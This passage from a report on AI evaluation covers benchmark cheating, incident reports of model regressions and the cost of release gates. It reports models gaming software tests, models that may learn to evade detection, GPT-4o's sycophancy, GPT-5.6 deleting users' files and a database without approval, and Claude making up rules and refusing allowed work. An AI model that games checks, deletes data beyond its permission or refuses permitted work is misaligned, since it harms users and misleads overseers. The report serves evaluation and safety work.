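METR's actual estimate is more fragile because few of its tasks are long. Only 5 of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Estimates of 71 or 270 hours therefore depend on extending a curve far past most of the data. *How to game the METR plot* raised a similar objection to earlier results, noting that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025.

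METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the horizon if the model could have done some of the work honestly. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes gave a figure well outside the range that the tasks can measure. All three numbers also depend on METR having found the cheating. The intervals don't include the uncertainty about which counting rule is right.

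METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

How to score cheating runs depends on what the score will be used to decide. The candidate with 380 honest passes and 20 cheating ones scores 76% if cheating counts as failure, 79.2% if the team discards those runs and 80% if they count as successes. A release gate should count them as failures, since users would get code that doesn't do what they asked. Testers who want to know whether a model is capable of something dangerous shouldn't simply count them as failures, because a model that took a shortcut may also have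 been able to do the task properly. They can close the loophole and run the task again.

### When the instructions allow a lookup

Evaluators disagree on whether a model is cheating when it uses an available answer that nobody told it to avoid. AISI's definition covers actions that the rules prohibit or that are outside the task's scope. CAISI's is broader and depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, whether or not the model could have known that. Terminal-Bench allows internet access in its tasks but gives a run zero if the agent found the solution online. It distinguishes what it calls cheating from reward hacking, and removes the whole submission for cheating.

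The model arguably doesn't deserve blame. A competent programmer who runs into a bug checks whether somebody has already fixed it, and an employer would usually be pleased. Jain accepts that some evaluations should leave the internet open to test this skill.

But a score can be misleading even if the model did nothing wrong. New bugs in private code have no published fix to copy, so a company that wants an agent for that work learns little from a score earned by looking up fixes. Blocking the internet, however, would understate how useful the agent is to a company whose programmers mostly deal with known bugs in public software. The organisation running the test has to choose which ability it wants to measure and make the instructions match.

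In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI acknowledges that its Cybench prompt did not forbid models from looking up solutions. Its CVE-Bench prompt banned any additional information about the flaw, even though CAISI considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. CAISI rewrote both sets of rules, which also reduced false alarms from its transcript reviewers.

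A written rule isn't enough if the grader still rewards models that break it, because models that obey will then score lower. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline and limits security tasks to package downloads and a list of approved sites. Epoch AI blocks the network on SWE-bench Verified and removes the later code history. Where evaluators can't close a loophole, CAISI suggests having a judge model check for rule violations and fail any run that contains one.

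### Newer models

In autumn 2026, CAIS released CheatBench, a benchmark that measures how often models take shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. The security company Gray Swan published its own figures from 25 test scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, they range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

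Grok and Gemini are near the top in both sets of results, but the rate for Opus 5.5 is almost three times as high on CheatBench as in the other set. That difference is unsurprising, given how much o3's rate varied between METR's task sets. In AISI's tests, more capable models didn't consistently try to cheat more often, which AISI takes as evidence that a developer's training methods matter as well as the model's ability.

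A low cheating rate may mean that a model cheats less or that it cheats in ways the test doesn't detect. METR warned in its post on Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more concerned, because future models may have learned to evade detection. It added that testing before release can't determine which explanation is right without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

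## Regressions that passed the checks: published incident reports

Companies rarely explain in detail how a worse version reached their users. OpenAI did so for a ChatGPT update in April 2025, and Anthropic did so for server faults that summer and for changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. In each case the company had run its usual checks, and complaints from users helped reveal the problem.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

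On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (trying to please the user) in check. The updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

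Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model generally did well on automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and users who got the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

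The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for up to five days.

OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Its A/B test was also a weak check on this change, because one of its metrics was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. The test was therefore not a held-out check, and it shared any bias towards agreeable answers in the training ratings.

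Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. He argues that because researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, they easily underweight what they can't measure. He thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it extended its evaluations, and rejects the suspicion that it made the model flattering on purpose.

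The testers were right, but that doesn't show how much weight their unease deserves. Lambert points out that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Without a record of how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, nobody can say how many false alarms this will cause.

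Whether the update was a regression depends on the standard. Users in the A/B test seemed to prefer it, but it was clearly worse by OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

### Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic's first case involved the servers that run Claude. Three faults overlapped.

The first to appear was a routing error. On August 5, Anthropic's system began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how the system spread requests across servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

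Output corruption began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, producing Thai characters in an English answer, for example, or obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault was in how Claude selects tokens. Anthropic's software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable ones, and that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

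| Fault | Models | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Fix deployed from September 4, complete on Anthropic's own platform by September 16 |
| Output corruption | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 for Opus, September 2 for Sonnet |
| Token-selection fault | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | September 4 for Haiku, September 12 for Opus 3 |

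Anthropic's normal checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial with a small "canary" group before a wider release. These checks missed problems that users began complaining about in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the team didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

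Anthropic says it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing error was also difficult to detect. Suppose, for example, that a task on the wrong server is 20 percentage points less likely to pass. If 0.8% of tasks go there, the average score falls by 0.16 points, or less than one task in 500. If 16% go there, it falls by 3.2 points. A gate with 500 tasks would have a fair chance of detecting that drop, but only if it ran on the public servers during the worst hour.

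The error rate also depended on the platform used to reach the model. On Google's cloud platform, the error affected less than 0.0004% of requests, or fewer than one in 250,000, so an outside tester there would almost certainly not have seen it.

The token-selection fault was hard to pin down because it depended on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a rerun might not reproduce the fault.

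Anthropic later developed evaluations that better distinguish a working server set-up from a broken one, and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which doesn't need a large sample because even one Thai word in an English answer is strong evidence of a fault.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic traced six weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model, so the model itself was not at fault in this case either. Anthropic knew that one of the changes would slightly reduce quality, but it expected no loss from the other two.

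The deliberate change was to effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced delay on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, yet most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

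The evaluation detected this decline, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems, which conflicts with Anthropic's account of this one.

The first unintended fault was a caching bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn. The model gradually lost its record of why it was doing the task that way, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected, because Claude Code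 could no longer reuse stored text.

The change had passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an evaluation task normally runs without a break. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

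When Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence that using Opus 4.7 would have prevented the incident, because Anthropic doesn't report how many correct changes Opus 4.7 would also have flagged.

The other unintended fault came from the short-answer instruction of April 16. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

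Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations the broader set contained, how many tasks were in the one where scores fell, or whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points. With enough evaluations, a drop in at least one is likely by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop, though their results aren't fully independent if both attempted the same tasks. Removing the line was sensible either way, because the company gave up only shorter answers.

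From March 4 to April 20, at least one of the three changes was in place on all but about six days. Users were again the first to notice. Stella Laurenzo, for example, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, it showed the model doing less research before editing code, and the symptoms it described closely match the causes Anthropic found, although Anthropic's report doesn't confirm every claim.

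### Why the checks missed them

The causes call for different remedies, and a larger test suite helps with only some of them.

| Cause | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the property | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | A new evaluation of that property |
| The check was too insensitive | The routing error at 0.8%, perhaps the short-answer instruction | More tasks, less noise, or a test aimed at the suspected fault |
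| The tested system differed from the one users had | The caching bug, the routing error | Tests on the public build and the production servers |
| People saw evidence and outweighed it | Testers' unease about GPT-4o, the lower effort setting | A rule, set before the results arrive, about what blocks a release |

If OpenAI had given GPT-4o ten times as many mathematics and coding tasks, it would have measured the model's scores more precisely but learned nothing about sycophancy. More tasks would have helped Anthropic detect the regression from the short-answer instruction only if its original evaluations covered the affected work but were too small. We can't tell from Anthropic's account whether that was the case, because its second set of evaluations was broader and may have added new kinds of task as well as more tasks.

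Anthropic's main remedy for the caching bug is to have more of its staff use the exact public build. That removes one difference between staff and users, but the display experiment suppressed the bug in the public build too. A test that left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for several turns would have been more direct. But somebody has to think of such a test first, and there are very many possible combinations of settings and circumstances.

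Anthropic now runs a broad evaluation suite for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that could reduce the model's intelligence, it adds a waiting period and a gradual rollout, so that fewer users encounter any regression the suite misses.

### Later incidents

Later cases repeat some of these causes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the mildest. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced much of the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for that personality tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin", so they used the word about 78 times as often as other answers did.

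The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause. Frequent mentions of goblins do little harm, but they arose in the same way as GPT-4o's sycophancy, from a reward with a side effect that nobody was measuring and that lowered no evaluation score.

Shortly after GPT-5.6 launched in July 2026, users reported that it had deleted their files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that when the model had full access to a computer without a sandbox, it tried to redefine the `$HOME` setting to create a temporary folder and accidentally deleted the user's whole home folder. OpenAI spoke of "a handful" of cases. According to Mediafax's Romanian-language report *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, one engineer said he had lost an entire production database.

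OpenAI had seen a warning in its own tests. The system card, its published report on the model's testing, says that GPT-5.6 took "severity 3" actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations. These are actions users wouldn't expect and would find unacceptable, such as deleting data without approval, disabling monitoring or sending sensitive data to unauthorised services. The tests therefore showed a general decline but didn't necessarily reveal the `$HOME` mistake.

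In November 2026, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work, especially AI research. The Russian report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) quotes the company's spokesman, Edwin Arbus, who denied this and blamed overcaution. He said that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do.

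Anthropic had already measured a related problem. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying architecture as Fable 5.2, reports that the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks. In repeated coding tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. The coding figures suggest a decline from the earlier model, but the Russian report gives no earlier figure to compare with the 63%. In further tests, Anthropic found that different instructions and changes to the harness could reduce the early stopping. These results don't establish what went wrong in the sessions that users complained about.

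### Why complaints were hard to read

A company could watch user complaints for regressions that its evaluations miss, but people also complain when nothing has changed. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison found Anthropic's 2025 incident notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. In 2023, many users said that GPT-4 was getting "dumber", and OpenAI denied having made significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

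Real faults can also produce contradictory complaints. During the 2025 routing error, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first one, so one user could get many bad answers in a row while others saw no problem. In the Claude Code case, each change affected a different group of users at a different time. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes one user who found the program slow, another who called it superficial, and a third who wondered whether mixing tasks in one long conversation was to blame. Many users suspected cost-cutting.

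A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active during the routing error had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of a fault, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of encountering one. Users can therefore be right about a problem that hardly changes the average score. Anthropic's engineers had trouble checking users' reports because privacy rules limit their access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback.

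OpenAI faced a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after releasing GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. Its staff had seen no decline in their own use or in the main product figures. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports what a dedicated team found when it spent a week testing possible causes one by one. There was no single large fault, but there were several small ones:

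- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it.
- Answers became less accurate when Codex had summarised a long conversation several times to save space, and more sessions were using this feature.
- A bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

More people were also using Codex, more often and with more tools attached. If the number of users doubles and quality stays the same, complaints will probably double too, so a company has to compare complaints with usage. Evaluations also suggested that simpler set-ups worked better, so some users may have got worse results even if Codex had not changed.

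The team also added a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI moved all its staff to the set-up that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on for some users and not others.

Even this search may have missed a regression. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, traces one to a security change in the command-line version of Codex that shipped on October 1, 2025. By this account, the regression remained when OpenAI published its findings on October 31, and OpenAI fixed it only in January 2026, after the developer reported the cause. This is one person's timeline, though it links to the public code changes.

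Asking the model for an explanation doesn't help much, because an apology isn't evidence of a fault. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* cites startup founder Drew Breunig, who pointed out during the November 2026 dispute that a model almost always apologises after a session goes badly, even if it made the right decision.

Users usually can't check whether a company has deliberately degraded a model, and companies have repeatedly denied doing so. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But in June 2026, during the first two days of Fable 5's release, it limited some answers to requests about developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, dropped them on June 10 and later called them a mistake. The limits were meant for safety, not to save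 money, but a user who noticed worse answers and suspected a hidden cause would have been right.

### What the published cases leave out

Companies' accounts of their own failures can change as they learn more. Anthropic's first notice about its 2025 faults, quoted by Willison (2025), described a problem with Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. An interim notice, which Willison quoted in September, reported a separate bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On September 12, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The full report five days later described three faults, the earliest from August 5.

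Outsiders can seldom test the explanations. After the Claude Code report, some commenters suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to save money rather than to reduce delays. One Reddit user claimed that the short-answer instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. That user reported better results with a workaround, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's impression can't establish that the diagnosis was right or that the instructions were still there.

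Published incident reports usually follow complaints, so they are biased towards faults that are large, visible or irritating. InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that a decline that is obvious when somebody works with the model directly may stay hidden in an automated process until several tasks later. Published reports probably underrepresent these hidden declines. A company that never publishes reports will appear to have had no incidents.

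The biggest gap is the number of regressions that the checks caught, which neither company has published for answer quality. Three serious misses in a year could mean a poor gate if it tested 30 changes, or a very good one if it tested 3,000. OpenAI has published a similar count for speed and availability. Its Performance Factory, a system of AI agents that investigates slowdowns and loss of service in ChatGPT, tracked more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months and found the root cause in over 600. Each investigation began with an alert, so these figures leave out slowdowns that didn't trigger one.

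## Counting the cost of missed regressions and false alarms

To decide whether a gate is worth having and how strict to make it, a company needs to know the gate's error rates, what each kind of error costs, and what the program costs to run.

### What a missed regression costs

A missed regression harms users until the company removes it, and then the company has to pay for the clean-up:

cost = affected uses per day × harm per affected use × days in use + diagnosis + rollback + compensation + lost trust

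Anthropic's reports give some of these quantities. In August 2025, the routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days before a change made it much more common. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of requests or put a value on a bad answer, so suppose there were 2 million requests a day and each misrouted one did $1 of harm on average, mostly in wasted time. With 16,000 misrouted requests a day, the harm over those 24 days would be $384,000. In the worst hour, when the error affected 16% of requests, the harm would be about $13,000, nearly as much as in a whole day at 0.8%.

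A repair can have a lasting drawback. Anthropic fixed the token-selection fault by switching to a more exact method that was slightly less efficient. Compensation may also go to more people than the fault affected. After the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, although each fault had affected a different group.

Lost trust is the hardest item to measure, because a customer who leaves months later may have several reasons. If a fault affected some users and not others, the company can compare cancellations in the two groups. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a total cost in its incident reports, so outsiders can only guess what a missed regression costs a large developer.

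### What the program costs to run

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of less than $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that the average cost of a SWE-bench Verified task on this leaderboard ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. One run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost up to $2,829.

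*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for three recent models. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a construction finance benchmark, is much cheaper to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) surveys costs, including those of PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate research papers.

| Benchmark | Size | Cost of one evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
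| CFAgentBench | 40 tasks, five attempts each | Under $3 for open-weight models, an estimated $35 to $57 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | *CFAgentBench* |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 tasks | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | About $9,500, including the judge model | Hugging Face |

Switching models can also change a company's bill, even if the score stays the same. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks for comparing AI models, but the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable.

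Repeating evaluations multiplies these costs. Hugging Face calculates that running every evaluation in the $40,000 study eight times would cost about $320,000. A program that tests a changing product also has to keep paying for new runs. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Their records cover 574 runs of its 519-question benchmark over 52 days, about 11 a day, with each run taking about three hours. They don't give a price, but at $760 a run, the cost Shi and colleagues report for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 574 runs would cost about $436,000.

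Several methods make evaluation cheaper, but some of them weaken a test for regressions. Shi and colleagues stop an agent as soon as a small classifier can predict whether it will pass. This saved 26% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified but shifted pass rates by 1.1 points on average, more than a third the size of a 3-point decline. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which preserves the ranking of agents with 44% to 70% fewer tasks. But this drops the tasks a product nearly always passes, which are the ones a regression suite needs. She and Lin tested a method that reuses old verdicts for questions that have consistently passed, so it would miss a new failure on those questions. They instead deployed a fixed subset of questions that covers the whole range of difficulty.

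The largest savings come from choosing among many agents. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tested all candidates briefly, then tested only the promising ones further. This met its selection target on SWE-bench for 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent fully. A release gate usually compares only two versions, so it can't save money this way.

A budget also has to allow for runs that produce no usable results. Kapoor and colleagues paid for expensive evaluations with one scaffold before they discovered a data leak in it, and they had to exclude the results.

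### What a false alarm costs

When the gate blocks a sound change, people have to investigate, and users wait longer for the improvement. The published figures come from flaky tests in ordinary software. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) cites an industrial case study in which developers spent 1.28% of their time repairing such tests, which cost $2,250 a month. In *FlakyGuard* (2025), eight of 19 developers surveyed estimated that an automatic repair tool had saved them at least a day per flaky test, though nobody measured the time.

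The cost of false alarms doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to their number, because one repair may end many of them. Parry and colleagues studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters whose tests tended to fail together. The average cluster had 13.5 tests.

Investigating an alarm from an agent evaluation can cost more because reruns are expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that confirming a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each version. At $760 a run, the 18 runs cost about $13,700, excluding staff time.

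Delays can also be long. A developer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) described a project whose tests failed at the start of every month. For about five days each time, the developer couldn't tell whether new work was breaking anything.

False alarms also make people pay less attention to later alarms. *Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Castelluccio and Palomba, 2019) surveyed 121 developers and found that flaky tests can affect schedules and developers' confidence in the test suite. Spotify engineers quoted in *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) consider this loss of confidence the real harm.

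### A year of releases in dollars

The team in the earlier example tests 100 changes a year, 10 of which cause a 3-point drop. Suppose each missed regression costs $500,000, each false alarm $20,000 and each check $2,000. These values are invented but seem plausible given the figures above. For example, $2,000 would pay for one run of each version on SWE-bench Verified and a little staff time.

The weaker of the two 500-task gates described earlier, which gives each version different tasks, detects 32% of the harmful changes, while the paired gate detects 69%. Both raise false alarms for 5% of the harmless changes.

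| | No gate | Weaker gate | Paired gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes released | 10 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Cost of missed regressions | $5.00 million | $3.40 million | $1.55 million |
| Cost of false alarms | – | $0.09 million | $0.09 million |
| Cost of checks | – | $0.20 million | $0.20 million |
| Total | $5.00 million | $3.69 million | $1.84 million |
| Net benefit | – | $1.31 million | $3.16 million |

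The weaker gate leaves $3.4 million of losses but is still worth about $1.3 million a year. Pairing the tasks adds another $1.85 million without any extra runs. The table leaves out the work of fixing regressions the gate catches, since the team would otherwise have to fix them after release.

### When to stop a release

The team can also use these costs to decide how much evidence it needs before stopping a change. Let p be the probability that the change is harmful, L the cost of a missed regression and C the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the change has an expected cost of pL. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the stop is a mistake only if the change is harmless. Stopping is cheaper when

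pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(C + L)

With the invented values, the threshold is 20,000/520,000, or about 4%.

The cost rule is based on how likely it is that this change is harmful, which depends partly on how common harmful changes are. The conventional 5% significance test looks similar, but it is based only on how often a harmless change would score this badly.

The candidate with the short-answer prompt, for example, scored 2 points lower, a drop too small to trigger the 5% test on the paired gate. If every harmful change causes a true drop of exactly 3 points, a measured drop of 2 points is about 2.1 times as likely from a harmful change as from a harmless one. The odds that the change was harmful were 10 to 90 before the test, so they are now about 21 to 90, a probability of 19%. Releasing the candidate still has an expected cost of about $95,000, compared with $16,000 for stopping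 it.

Under the cost rule, the paired gate should stop any candidate with a net loss of more than about four tasks, whereas the 5% test stops one only at a net loss of 12. The stricter gate would catch 94% of the harmful changes but also stop about 28% of the harmless ones. Its total cost would be about $1.0 million a year instead of $1.84 million.

That saving depends on engineers taking every alarm seriously. The stricter gate would raise about 25 false alarms a year instead of 4 or 5. If the extra false alarms led engineers to dismiss one in five real alarms, another 1.9 regressions would reach users at a cost of about $940,000, more than the stricter gate would save.

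The rule also implies that, without a gate, the team should stop and investigate all 100 changes, because each has a 10% chance of being harmful before any test, which is above the 4% threshold. At $20,000 each, the investigations would cost $2 million, far less than the weaker gate's total of $3.69 million with a 5% test. But this assumes that a $20,000 investigation always determines correctly whether a change is harmful. Anthropic spent over a week finding one fault that it already suspected, so many investigations would probably cost more or miss the problem.

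*AgentAssay* (2026) instead passes a version only if the test finds no significant decline and is sensitive enough to detect a decline of a stated size. If the test isn't sensitive enough, the verdict is "inconclusive". If the test were required to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop, neither of the 500-task gates could ever pass a version. This rule prevents a team from mistaking a weak test for an all-clear, but the team still has to decide whether to release the change.

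Companies sometimes act on a small probability of a fault without calculating it. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4 after a long investigation, but rolled back the change for that model anyway. This makes sense if a rollback does much less harm than leaving a real fault in place.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 5% test.

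| Changed assumption | Stop when the probability of harm exceeds | Net benefit of weaker gate | Net benefit of paired gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $1.31 million | $3.16 million |
| 2 harmful changes instead of 10 | 4% | $0.02 million | $0.39 million |
| $50,000 per missed regression | 29% | −$0.13 million | $0.06 million |
| $100,000 per false alarm | 17% | $0.95 million | $2.80 million |
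| $10,000 per check | 4% | $0.51 million | $2.36 million |

The weaker gate loses money if a missed regression costs less than about $91,000. The cost of a false alarm matters less because the 5% test raises few false alarms. The results depend mostly on the number of harmful changes and the cost of missing one. Companies usually don't know either figure, although they know almost exactly what their checks cost.

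### Estimating how many regressions the gate missed

A team can estimate how many regressions its gate misses by making its product worse on purpose. It might delete a line from the system prompt, remove part of the conversation history or send some requests to a weaker model. It then runs each degraded version through the gate like any other candidate.

Suppose the gate catches 12 of 20 planted faults. Its estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 39% to 78%. If the gate also caught six real regressions during the year, the best estimate is that there were 6/0.60, or 10, in total and that it missed four. Across the interval, the estimate ranges from about two to about ten missed regressions, which would have cost between $0.8 million and $4.8 million. Planting 100 faults and catching 60 would narrow the interval to between 50% and 69%, but at $2,000 per check it would cost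 as much as the whole year's testing.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, planted seven faults in an agent that takes food orders. Each fault disabled one component, such as the one that hands difficult requests to a more capable tier. Six of the faults lowered the overall pass rate by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, but scores on the tests for the faulty component fell by 25 to 91 points. *Who Drifted* reports a similar result for a mild decline confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same cost.

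Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Zhang and colleagues had written each group of tests to check the component they later broke, so a large drop in that group was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that seven faults they chose themselves can't show whether the tests would catch a regression nobody foresaw. Their suite also had no cases for four of its 23 parts, including memory, and the harness reports those parts as uncovered rather than passed.

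Some planted faults are also much larger than real ones. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed key safety constraints from a system that handles support tickets, and the pass rate for following policy fell by 93 and 97 percentage points on two datasets. A gate that catches drops this large may still miss a 3-point drop. Real faults can be intermittent or exist only on the servers that users reach, like Anthropic's routing error.

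If planted faults are easier to catch than real ones, the estimate of missed regressions can be far too low. Suppose the gate catches 60% of planted faults but only 30% of real ones. Six caught regressions then imply 14 missed, not the four implied by the 60% rate. The team can reduce this error by having someone who didn't write the tests plant the faults, with sizes and frequencies copied from past incidents.

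A team can test its gate without inventing faults by restoring an old version that it knows was bad and checking whether the gate would stop it. The team has to leave out any tests it added because of that incident, or the gate will catch the fault too easily. Somebody eventually noticed these past faults, so they are probably larger and more visible than the ones nobody has found.

A team can also count the regressions that users found. If the gate caught six in a given period and users reported another two, its sensitivity was at most about 75%, because there may have been others that nobody found.

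A lack of later rollbacks is weaker evidence. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* reports that over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, no version that passed the gate later triggered a rollback. But the same gate judged the later runs, so a regression that its tests didn't cover would have gone unnoticed every time.

### Harms that are hard to price

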